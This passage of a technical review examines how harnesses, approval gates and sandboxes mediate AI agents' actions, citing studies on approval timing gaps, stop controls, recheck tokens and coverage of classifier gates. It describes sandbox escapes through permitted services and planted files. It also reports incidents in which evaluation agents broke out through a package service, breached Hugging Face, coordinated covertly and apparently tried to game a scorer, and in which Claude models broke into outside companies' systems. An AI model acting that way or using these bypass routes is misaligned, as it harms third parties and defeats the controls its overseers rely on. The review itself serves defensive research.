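OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar pair of controls. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox limits what commands can do, and an approval policy determines when Codex must ask for approval. Network access is off by default. OpenAI reports that when it uses Codex itself, it allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. But OpenAI also offers a mode that removes the sandbox.

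These are the developers' descriptions of their own products, and they do not report how many attacks the combined controls stop.

Silverlock proposes making the harness and the network respond together to what an agent has read. In one example, a finance agent collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary. The harness withholds the report from the agent until both layers confirm they have closed the routes to the processor and its support desk. The agent cannot reopen these routes during the task. If it then follows planted instructions in a ledger to send the account history to the support desk, the harness refuses the tool call and the network blocks any direct connection. The summary can contain only a status and totals, with no free text.

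Cloudflare sells network security products, and the proposal includes no measurements. The proposal also makes both layers depend on one shared record of what the agent may still do. If that record is unavailable, the harness must keep holding the report, and the finance team must wait for its summary.

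## Does an approval still hold when the action takes effect?

A mediating layer decides whether to allow an action before the action takes effect. Security researchers call the interval a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In that time, a file, an account balance or the arguments of the request can change. The definition of a tool can also change, since MCP does not tie an approval to one version of a tool.

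Suppose the bookkeeper approves a £520 payment to the stationer at 10:00. The request identifies the stationer by a supplier code, and the payment tool looks up the bank details when it runs. At 10:05, a forged letter persuades a clerk to replace the stationer's account number with an attacker's. At 10:10, the tool sends the money to the attacker. The supplier code and the amount are the same ones the bookkeeper saw, and every check gave the right result when the harness ran it.

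*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on the gap between approval and action in agents. One showed that attackers could exploit it in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. The other, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), introduced a benchmark of 66 tasks and tested three defences: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the checked data for changes, and merging the tool that checks with the tool that acts. Together these reduced the rate of vulnerable runs only from 12 to 8 per cent.

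Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In five, the product still accepted an approval after the facts behind it had changed. In the other 12, the facts had not changed, but the product carried out an action that the approval did not cover. A harness therefore has to check both that an approval is still current and that it covers the exact action.

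Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models would notice on their own that a permission had been lost. When told in time, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised effects, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. When not told, all five mostly completed their tasks with unauthorised effects, even when they could have found this out by reading a record.

### When a pause does not stop everything

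An approval can also fail because the harness keeps working while it waits for the answer. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls in six agent frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build harnesses. Khan reads the names and documentation of these controls as implying four guarantees:

- **Approval:** no action that the control covers takes effect between the pause and the decision.
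- **Rejection:** a rejected action never takes effect.
- **Resumption:** each action takes effect at most once, even if the harness repeats a step.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** after the harness reports that a run has stopped, nothing more from that run takes effect.

The vendors do not formally promise any of this. For example, LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which Khan takes to mean the whole run rather than one branch.

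The tests run without a model. Each is a small fixed program that sets up one situation, such as an approval pause alongside another action, and writes to a log at the moment the action would take effect. Khan defined violations in advance, so the log shows whether one occurred.

Suppose the accounts assistant requests, in the same step, the £520 payment, which needs approval, and an email telling the stationer that the money is on its way. The harness holds the payment for the bookkeeper's approval but sends the email while she is deciding. If she rejects the payment, the stationer has already received a false message. Khan calls this a sibling leak and found it in all five frameworks that can request approval before an action. The sixth, CrewAI, requests human feedback only after a tool has run.

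| Framework | Parallel action runs during the pause | Earlier action repeats on resumption | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes | no |
| CrewAI | has no such pause | not tested | yes | yes, and the caller hears of the timeout only afterwards |
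| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The actions repeat because LangGraph and its JavaScript version resume by rerunning the interrupted step from the start. If the step made a payment before it paused, the payment goes out twice. In the five Python frameworks, the cancellation failures involved tools that ran on a separate worker thread and kept running after the harness had reported that the run was over.

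Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval pause ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran during it, and neither did any of the 363 actions placed after the approval. A developer can therefore protect a payment in LangGraph by putting the approval directly before it. A pause on a parallel branch does not reliably hold back the payment.

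### How often do models trigger the leak?

The leak occurs only when a model requests a consequential action and at least one other action in the same turn. Khan wrote ten tasks and ran each 100 times per model. GPT-4o combined actions in this way in 14 per cent of runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 8 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Flash never did. The rate varied widely by task, and GPT-4o combined actions in 75 of 100 runs of a clean-up task but in none of a transfer task.

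Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and gave them three of the tasks that had produced the plan. The consequential action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Leaks in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

Every run with the triggering plan leaked, which was almost inevitable because Khan's workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. The 215 leaks therefore measure how often models combine calls on tasks that encourage it, in a workflow where the approval does not come directly before the action.

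On ordinary tasks, the models mostly made changes one at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, which simulates retail and airline customer service. Of these, 71 included a consequential action, and none combined it with a harmless lookup. Claude never requested two consequential actions in the same turn, but GPT-4o did in 9 of the 52 turns where it requested any. Khan therefore describes the everyday gap as latent.

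But developers can't rely on this habit. When Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each needed two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, the model requested both changes at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also induce the plan by planting a refund instruction in a support ticket. GPT-4o then produced the plan in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none.

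Public bug trackers contained 13 reports of related failures, mostly repeated actions and confusion between pending approvals. None described an action that ran while someone was still deciding.

### SoundGate's four repairs

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that each tool must consult before it acts. A wrapper of about 20 lines around the tool sends SoundGate an identifier for the run and a key that names the action, such as "pay invoice 41". The wrapper performs the action only if SoundGate releases it. SoundGate applies its rules in this order:

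1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action. A leftover thread therefore cannot make a payment after the cancellation.
2. If it has already released this key in this run, it refuses the action as a duplicate, which prevents a second payment when a step runs again.
3. If someone has rejected this key, it refuses the action however often the agent asks.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a decision arrives. Otherwise it releases the action.

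With SoundGate, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, and other branches can still read and compute while one action waits. Metis avoids the leak by holding back the whole batch of calls, including harmless ones.

If the assistant generates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate cannot recognise a repeated payment. If the key contains only the supplier and the amount, SoundGate will refuse a second genuine £300 invoice from the same supplier in the same run. A key made from the supplier, the amount and the invoice number avoids both problems.

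Khan used three tools to verify a model of SoundGate's decision rules. Verus proved the four properties for requests that arrive one at a time. TLC, a program that explores every state of a finite model, found no violation in 74.8 million states with requests arriving in any order. A proof in TLAPS extended the result to any number of runs and keys.

To compare the model with the real program, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations through both and found no differences. In three test cases, another tool, Loom, tried every order in which two threads could access the program's shared data and found no failures. Khan does not claim that these checks prove the code matches the model, but they did uncover two bugs during development, one of which could have released the same action twice.

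SoundGate adds little delay. In 20 retail conversations with every write approved immediately, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write and refused no writes. The delay is about 7 to 11 milliseconds if it also saves each decision to disk before replying, so that a crash can't erase the list of released actions.

All of this depends on complete mediation, because a tool that someone forgot to wrap acts without approval. Khan therefore tested Linux rules that let a tool's process connect only to SoundGate. Under these rules, an unwrapped tool fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. But a confined tool cannot contact the bank even after SoundGate releases the payment, so a trusted component outside the confined process would have to send it. File writes and messages between local programs need further rules.

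SoundGate would not have saved the stationer's £520 either. It stores a key and a decision but not the bank details behind them, and Khan says outdated information is outside its scope. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who has made the tests available for others to run.

### Can the decision, the record and the effect be one step?

Romanchuk and Bondar set a stricter condition for their membrane. One of their laws requires the decision, its record and the effect to happen as a single indivisible transition. Their formal definition also requires that at no point in any run has the effect occurred without the record.

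The second part is weaker than the first, although they present the two as equivalent. A harness that logs the approval of the £520 payment and then sends the payment satisfies the second part. If it crashes between those two steps, the log contains an approval for a payment that never happened, which a single transition would rule out.

Another law requires each decision to be reproducible from its record:

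Replay(policy version, context, record) = decision

The context is an agreed summary of the circumstances. An auditor who supplies the same three inputs must get the same answer, whether ALLOW, REJECT or QUARANTINE. The law does not require anyone to reconstruct why the model made the request. Suppose the harness refuses a £400 payment because the assistant has already spent £1,700 that day. To reproduce the refusal, the auditor needs that total and the £2,000 limit in force at the time.

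As written, the law is too easy to satisfy, because the record contains the decision and a replay program could read it back. Replay is a useful check only if the program recalculates the decision from the recorded facts. This works for a spending limit, but for the bookkeeper's judgement, or a classifier that might answer differently a second time, the record can show only what the decision was.

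Someone could also alter the record afterwards, so Romanchuk and Bondar require tamper-evident records, such as a chain in which each entry includes a digest of the one before it.

An approval and the change it permits can be processed in a single step when one system holds everything involved. For example, the firm's own database can record an approval and change a supplier's address in one transaction, so that either both happen or neither does. Similarly, Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change use up a one-time permission in the same operation.

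### When the reply gets lost

The bank is a separate system, so if the connection drops after the harness sends the £520 payment, the harness cannot determine whether the bank has paid. Zhu and Wang's escrowed budgets keep such money in quarantine for this reason. The harness also cannot update its own record and the bank's ledger together unless the bank takes part in the transaction. An ordinary payment therefore cannot satisfy the strict form of the law.

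Schrock (2026), in *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, sets out a procedure that does not need a single transition. For the stationer's payment, it would work like this:

1. The harness builds the exact request from facts it controls, including the account number, and freezes it.
2. It checks that the approval matches the frozen request and that the firm's current rules allow the payment.
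3. It uses up the one-time approval and reserves the money from the budget.
4. It saves a record that the payment is about to go out.
5. It sends the payment with a unique identifier.
6. It marks the payment as executed, failed or indeterminate.

After a timeout or dropped connection, the payment stays indeterminate until the bank gives an authenticated answer about that exact payment, and the harness must not retry it in the meantime. If the harness crashes after the fourth step, it must treat the payment as indeterminate when it restarts, even if it sent nothing. After a confirmed failure, another attempt counts as a new action and has to go through the procedure again.

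The unique identifier is most useful if the bank recognises repeats, as Zhu and Wang's gateway does. If the bank can neither recognise repeats nor report what happened to a payment, the harness still avoids paying twice, but the stationer may wait a long time for the money.

Schrock's document is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 22 January 2027. It reports no tests and relies on two other unfinished drafts by Schrock. It is also meant to work with drafts by other people, including two by Munoz that define signed records of permission decisions. Schrock warns that a valid signature on a permit shows that the signer issued it, but not that a person approved the payment or that the bank made it.

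### Rechecking just before the action

Freezing the account number at 10:00 would have kept the stationer's money from the attacker. But if the stationer had really changed banks at 10:05, the payment would have gone to the old account. The alternative is to check the stationer's details again just before paying, and not pay if they have changed.

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tests a system of this kind, called BSC-R. When it approves an action, it issues a token:

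τ = MAC_k(a ‖ π(z) ‖ n)

Here a is the exact action, z is the security-relevant state at the time of approval, and π selects the facts from that state that must not change. The symbol ‖ joins the items together, and n is a number that the system accepts only once. MAC_k is a code that only someone with the secret key k can compute, so the system can detect any alteration.

Just before the action takes effect, the component that performs it recalculates the code from the current state. It refuses to proceed if the action or any selected fact has changed, if someone has revoked the permission, or if n has already been used. If π includes the stationer's account number, the payment at 10:10 fails and the bookkeeper has to look at it again.

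Shu took 10,302 proposed actions from runs of AgentDojo and used a separate program to change the circumstances after approval. The changes made 4,403 of the actions invalid and left 5,899 valid.

| What the final check compares | Invalid actions carried out | Valid actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the only check is at approval | 100% | 100% |
| The action | 60.5% | 100% |
| The state and authority | 39.0% | 100% |
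| All of these together | 0% | 100% |

These are artificial changes, and Shu had to discard the first version of the experiment because its validation was circular.

The recheck does not defend against prompt injection. In 2,847 AgentDojo runs under attack, the agent completed 80.6 per cent of its tasks and 1.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded, both with and without the recheck. If a planted instruction leads to an approved payment and nothing changes afterwards, the recheck will not block it.

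Shu also ran BSC-R on 3,460 scenarios written for CONTINUITY, a rival system by Zheng and Yang. BSC-R allowed all 700 legitimate actions, stopped all 1,200 invalid actions that its selected facts covered, and handled all 160 cases of repeated requests correctly. But it allowed an invalid effect in 25 per cent of the full set of 2,560 attacks, while CONTINUITY allowed none on its own test suite. The failures mostly involved facts that π left out, such as where data had come from or whether an action had taken an alternative route.

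Selecting too many facts causes needless refusals. An earlier version of BSC-R compared an internal identifier for each permission. The surrounding software sometimes generated a new identifier for an unchanged permission, so BSC-R refused legitimate actions. The same would happen at the firm if a change to the stationer's phone number cancelled an approved payment. Each needless refusal would also add to the prompts that wear down the bookkeeper's attention.

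Issuing and checking a token took a median of 87 microseconds in isolation. In a later test that also stored a lasting record of used tokens, the median was 21 milliseconds.

Shu's guarantee assumes that the component performing the action can use up the token and carry out the action in one step. The firm's harness cannot do that with an outside bank. It can recheck the account number a few milliseconds before it sends the payment, which makes the gap much shorter than ten minutes but does not close it.

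## How much of an agent's activity do mediating layers cover when measured?

Rechecking a payment just before it goes out helps only if the payment passes through the component that does the rechecking. A harmful action can escape a mediating layer in three ways. The operator may have left its channel off the list, so that no rule exists for it. The channel may be on the list but have a route that avoids the layer. Or the action may reach the layer, which wrongly allows it. The layer therefore stops this share of harmful actions:

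share stopped = share on a listed channel × share of those that reach the layer × share of those that it refuses

If the firm achieves 90 per cent on each factor, it stops only 73 per cent of harmful actions. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo mostly measure the last factor, because the agent can act only through the tools they provide.

### Two conditions for a guarantee

Romanchuk and Bondar make the first two factors conditions of their model. Channel completeness requires the list to cover every path by which an agent could change something outside or enlarge its own powers. They concede that one unmodelled side channel invalidates any claim that every effect has a recorded decision. The other condition, non-bypass, requires the structure of the system to force every such change through the membrane:

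ExternalEffect(act, s, s′) ⇒ ThroughMembrane(act, s, s′)

Here the action act takes the system from state s to state s′. If the accounts assistant has even one script that can pay someone without a decision, the condition is false for the whole system.

Romanchuk and Bondar call a bypass a violation of the model's assumptions, "not a recoverable implementation flaw". That is too severe as practical advice, since the firm can close a bypass once it finds one. But it is a fair description of the period before the firm finds it, because the membrane's log can't show actions that bypassed it.

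A firm that measures coverage from the layer's own log will always get 100 per cent, because the log records only actions that pass through the layer. Romanchuk and Bondar require every real external change to appear in the records used for accounting, and warn that those records may otherwise under-report effects. The firm therefore needs a record that somebody else keeps, such as a bank statement for payments. If the statement lists 212 payments in a month and the log has 209 approvals, at least three payments lack a recorded decision. A file server's history could serve the same purpose for the shared folder. There may be no such record for text sent to an outside website.

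### Governed MCP: from 123 paths to 59

Son (2026) made an unusually explicit attempt in *Governed MCP* to count the routes by which an agent can act. Son, an independent researcher, wrote an operating system called Anima OS and put a gateway for tool calls in its kernel, the part that runs with full privileges. Agents run in a sandbox, where they cannot alter the gateway and can act only through functions that the kernel provides.

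The first version of the paper claimed that the gateway mediated all of 123 paths. In July 2026, Son withdrew that claim and published a new count of 59:

| Kind of path | Listed | Reach the gateway | Need no decision, according to Son | Ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to the sandbox | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls by ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
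| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

A test program inside the running system produced this count and listed each path with the mechanism that checks it. It also sent a trial request through the gateway for each of the 20 tools, without running the tool, and confirmed that a decision came back. It then checked that the gateway refused a dangerous trial request. The figures come from one run.

The coverage rate depends on which paths are counted. The gateway mediates 43 of all 59 paths (73 per cent), or 43 of 49 (88 per cent) if the ten that supposedly need no decision are excluded. Three of those ten are read-only functions in the sandbox. The other seven are system calls that touch no governed resource, although Son elsewhere classes two of them as read-only. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle covers every access, so a strict auditor would want a reason for each read-only exemption. The count also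 differs slightly from Son's description of the sandbox, which implies 16 checked functions and two exempt ones.

The six ungated calls store data, fetch it or pass messages. An agent confined to the sandbox can't make system calls, so the gap affects only programs that run outside it. Son plans to gate the six calls at a later stage of development. The count doesn't measure how much activity goes through each call, so these six could account for almost none of a program's effects or most of them.

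### What the gateway costs and what it catches

Each tool call passes through six layers of checks, five of which don't use a language model. Son measured their average cost on 64 harmless calls:

| Step | Time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Check the form of the call | 0.10 |
| Check whether this class of agent may use the tool | 1.15 |
| Check how often the agent has called it | 0.02 |
| Search the arguments for known attack patterns | 7.50 |
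| Apply 12 fixed principles | 1.83 |
| Record the decision | 0.73 |
| Total | 11.33 |

The remaining layer uses a language model to judge whether the call is dangerous. The model outputs only the relative strength of two possible answers, "safe" and "dangerous", without an explanation. This takes about 358 milliseconds, some 30,000 times as long as everything else combined. Son measured this in ordinary hosting software on the same machine. Inside Anima OS, with different prompts, the check took about 2.6 seconds. All agents share one model, which checks one call at a time, so even at the faster speed the gateway can handle fewer than three calls a second.

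Son wrote 101 test calls and labelled 37 of them dangerous. The full gateway blocked 30 of the 37, along with 9 of the 64 harmless calls. Without the slow model check, it caught only 10 dangerous calls. By Son's count, all 20 MCP tools go through the gateway, but it still missed seven dangerous calls, partly because it blocks a call based on the model's output only when the model's confidence exceeds 0.90. Between 0.70 and 0.90, it allows the call and logs a warning.

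### What can an author's own count establish?

Son's count is evidence that each listed path had the stated treatment in one version of the system. It can't show that the list is complete, since a path that Son overlooked would be missing from both the list and the test.

Son's structural argument is stronger. The sandbox will not load a program that requires any function outside the list of 18, so an agent cannot gain access to another function just by requesting it. This limit still depends on the compiler that prepares sandboxed programs, and Son notes that researchers have found isolation flaws in it before. The argument also does not cover kernel flaws, hardware tampering or timing leaks.

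Son wrote the operating system, the gateway, the list and the test, and reports no attempt by outsiders to bypass the gateway. But the source code is open, and Son published a correction that made the result look worse. The fall from 123 fully mediated paths to 59 partly mediated ones is a good reason to distrust any coverage figure published without its list.

### An independent test of auto mode

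Counting actions, unlike counting paths, shows which routes agents actually take. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) counted actions in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier replaces most approval prompts, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. This is the stress test that Delattre and colleagues cite.

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 prompts covering four families of DevOps tasks (deploying and maintaining software). Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left something unspecified, such as which items the task covered or how much damage a mistake could do. The agents took 253 actions that changed a system's state, and the researchers compared each decision with a reference answer.

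Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that it should have blocked, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 73.8 to 87.4. Of all 253 actions, 36.8 per cent were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier does not judge. Among the 160 actions that it did judge, it missed 70.3 per cent of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 31.9 per cent of the acceptable ones. These percentages fit the following counts:

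| Route | Should have been blocked | Of these, blocked | Acceptable | Of these, wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 91 | 27 | 69 | 22 |
| File edits inside the project | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Total | 142 | 27 | 111 | 22 |

If these counts are right, a perfect classifier that still didn't check file edits would have stopped only 91 of the 142 actions, or 64 per cent. If the existing classifier had checked the file edits too, and judged them as well as it judged the rest, it would have stopped about 42, or 30 per cent. On these tasks, the classifier's errors therefore mattered more than its failure to cover file edits, although the gap in coverage is easier to describe and probably easier to fix.

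The gap was widest in tasks that involved cleaning up old material, where auto mode missed 92.9 per cent of the actions it should have blocked. When the expected command was unavailable, agents tended to edit the system's state files instead, with equivalent effect. No attacker was involved. Ji and colleagues conclude that auto mode was designed on the assumption that dangerous actions pass through the shell, but agents routinely get the same results by editing files.

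### Anthropic's figures and later changes

Ji and colleagues say Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17 per cent of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones in production traffic. They attribute the difference from their results to the workload and don't claim that Anthropic was wrong. Their prompts were deliberately ambiguous, so their 81 per cent miss rate doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

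The 17 per cent is also a weak estimate. According to a secondary account, besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, it came from only 52 over-eager agent actions, whereas the 0.4 per cent came from 10,000 real requests inside the company. With about nine misses in 52 actions, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the classifier missed 5.7 per cent.

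Anthropic has since changed auto mode to set aside users' broadest permission rules, because commands that matched them would skip the classifier. It also gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. This followed a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Across the attacks that Apollo shared and those it held back, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Among those held back, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the earlier version had caught.

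Neither change sends edits inside the project to the classifier. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement said auto mode routes "each tool call" through it, but the design sends fewer calls than that. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems published in October, tested Claude Code 2.1.288 and reported that file operations already allowed inside the working folder still skip the classifier. The exemption now affects more people because auto mode has become a more common default. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, though some other uses, including Anthropic's agent development kit, still start with manual approval.

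Two of Anthropic's other results are weaker evidence about coverage than they appear. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent.

Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of the manual approval sessions. Grading whole sessions is a good way to measure coverage because it can detect harm by any route. But the sample contained only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share data, and those users may have chosen their permission mode based on their work.

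### Tests that ought to fail

A developer can also test coverage by trying to cause the same effect another way and confirming that the attempt fails. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists such a negative check for each of seven families of effect.

The system, CXI, has a gate that compares every action with its manifest, a fixed description of the action. The gate allows an action only if there is authority for the values in its protected fields, for its exact effect and for carrying it out at all, and all three must refer to the same manifest. The accounts assistant could therefore quote an email in a note, but the email's text could not set a payment's approval status to "approved".

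| Family of effects | What must go through the gate | Negative check |
|---|---|---|
| Files | writing, deleting, moving and generating files | other file functions are blocked or lead to the gate |
| Commands | commands that trusted code has assembled, with sandbox rules | raw command text from an untrusted source does not run |
| Network and APIs | the destination, recipient and method | a different client program needs the same permission |
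| Code repositories | patches, branches and workflow changes | a patch cannot run directly or apply to another version |
| Memory | storing, retrieving and summarising | reads of unlabelled or outdated entries fail |
| Delegation | the receiving agent, its task and its permissions | text that comes back counts as untrusted |
| Packages and build systems | dependencies, registries and installation steps | side effects of installation need their own authority |

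A negative check on the firm's payments would use a test bank account. Someone would confirm that the payment tool can pay from the account and that none of the assistant's other tools or scripts can.

The table also shows that it is hard to agree on a complete list. Santos-Grueiro has no separate family for money, so a payment would presumably count as a network call. Romanchuk and Bondar have a channel for money but none for an agent's memory, because they count only outside effects and growth in the agent's powers. A planted instruction saved in memory could fall outside their list until the agent acted on it. An operator could compare several lists to look for effects that appear on only one.

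In 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised field, effect or action got through CXI's gate. The agent completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 it produced output that the system could not parse, in 61 it lacked authority for the effect, and in 35 it acted with authority but failed the task. Santos-Grueiro assumes complete mediation and says that a result has meaning only for paths that enter the gate. The evaluation's six kinds of test do not include a search for ways around the gate, so the result does not cover actions that never reached it.

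### What would count as evidence of completeness?

A list is most convincing when a program generates it from the same register the system uses to grant access. Son's 18 sandbox functions come close, because the loader rejects anything else. A list written from memory, such as the firm's table of eight channels, is little more than a starting point for testing.

Refusing by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, makes an incomplete list less dangerous. CXI does this for fields that its policy doesn't classify. But the refusal has to happen at a point that every route passes through. For example, a harness that rejects unknown tools doesn't stop a script from opening its own network connection.

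Everything that runs on one machine goes through the kernel, which is why AgentBouncer could catch harm hidden inside an approved tool. A layer placed there can still miss calls, as Son's six ungated calls show, because a developer has to connect each call to the gateway. Khan's Linux rules for SoundGate, for instance, covered only network connections.

Outside testers can find routes that the developer forgot or considered harmless, and they have less reason to choose a denominator that makes coverage look high. They can't prove that no route remains. If n independent tests find no bypass, the true bypass rate for cases of that kind is probably below about 3/n, which is 0.75 per cent for 400 tests. That bound is of little use for deliberate attacks, because an attacker searches for an open route instead of trying cases at random.

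For the accounts assistant, the most useful combination is probably a sandbox that blocks unknown connections, bank credentials that only the mediating layer holds, and a monthly comparison of the bank statement with the log. The first two close routes that nobody has thought of, and the comparison can reveal a payment that still gets through. The firm would have to repeat its negative checks whenever someone connects a new tool, because each connection can add routes that the earlier checks didn't cover.

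## What can still go wrong through a channel that is mediated?

Even if the harness checks every call the accounts assistant makes, a permitted call can still lead to harm after it goes through. The service that receives it may be able to do things the assistant can't, or another program may act on a file the assistant was allowed to write. A note the assistant saves today may influence a payment next week. A message that looks ordinary can also carry a secret in a code that its reader knows.

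### An allowed service has reach of its own

The assistant might be allowed to contact only one program on the network, an in-house converter that turns invoices into PDFs. The converter can download images from the web because some invoices link to a logo. If the assistant can make the converter request any address, it can reach the whole web through this permitted service. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) states the general rule that an agent gains the reach of any permitted service it can take over. Romanchuk and Bondar's graph would show the web two arrows away from the assistant only if somebody had drawn the arrow from the converter to the web.

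OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a mediated channel in July 2026. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran in isolated containers without direct internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this service had its own internet access to download packages. From 8 July, agents exploited flaws in the service to make it contact the internet for them.

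They then found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production workers (the processes that serve datasets), gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, whereas METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained each answer.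 OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though they say these agents are often unreliable. They did not try to confirm OpenAI's report.

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from these containers and now runs high-risk code in virtual machines. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster have independent network controls. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached internet service that some workflows need.

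Anthropic's cases from the same period appear to have a different cause. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet from, or while using, an outside company's test environment and then broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). A machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes them to misconfigured test environments. If so, the boundary the operators thought they had was missing. At OpenAI, the block on direct connections worked. On 9 July it stopped an agent that tried to reach the internet, and the agent then went through the package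 service.

The contrast is only partial, because OpenAI's configuration could also have been stricter. Many workloads shared one credential for the package service, which could contact far more than the package sites it needed. GitLab recommends limiting such a service to those sites and blocking requests that an ordinary client never makes. The firm could likewise stop its converter from downloading images.

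### Trusted software may act on what the agent writes

Suppose the firm's accounting program imports supplier details every night from a file in the shared folder. A planted instruction leads the assistant to change the stationer's account number in that file. The harness allows the change because the assistant has permission to write to the folder. The accounting program runs outside the boundary, under the bookkeeper's login, and accepts whatever the file contains. The next £180 payment to the stationer passes every check and goes to the attacker.

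*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven ways to get past the boundaries of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that trusted software outside the sandbox would later run or treat as safe. Several findings involved project settings files. These files specify how an editor should build or test a project, and some can make it start a program. Other findings involved a command whose name looked harmless but whose arguments made it unsafe, and a background service with more power than the agent.

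The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors for such handoffs, but the vendors' responses support the findings. Cursor fixed its flaws, and OpenAI paid a bounty for one in Codex. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because it considered them hard to exploit. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch them.

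A test in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) shows why a sandbox around the agent's commands doesn't solve this. The sandbox blocked 18 attacks of various kinds, but all eight that planted a file for later use succeeded once the developer ran the file outside the sandbox. The planted file may also be part of the work the agent hands back. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that this work can change files nobody has reviewed, including automated workflows that run when a developer next uploads code.

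Trusted software can also reveal information. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) considers a project in which the compiler needs to read source files that the agent must not see. If the agent can edit the build recipe, which tells the compiler what to do, it can make the build print those files, a weakness similar to the one in Hardy's compiler.

Cohen and colleagues recommend asking for approval when an agent changes a file that can start a program, and running helper programs under the same policy as the agent. This is practical for settings files but harder for code, because a coding agent mainly produces code that people intend to run. Someone has to review that code or run it in another sandbox. The firm has an easier option, which is to make the import program read bank details only from a folder that the assistant cannot change.

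### A planted note can wait

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examines attacks that outlast the session in which they begin. In a sleeper channel, untrusted text persists as a memory, a scheduled job, a changed file or a skill the agent has written for itself. It takes effect later through a different route, when the attacker may no longer be present.

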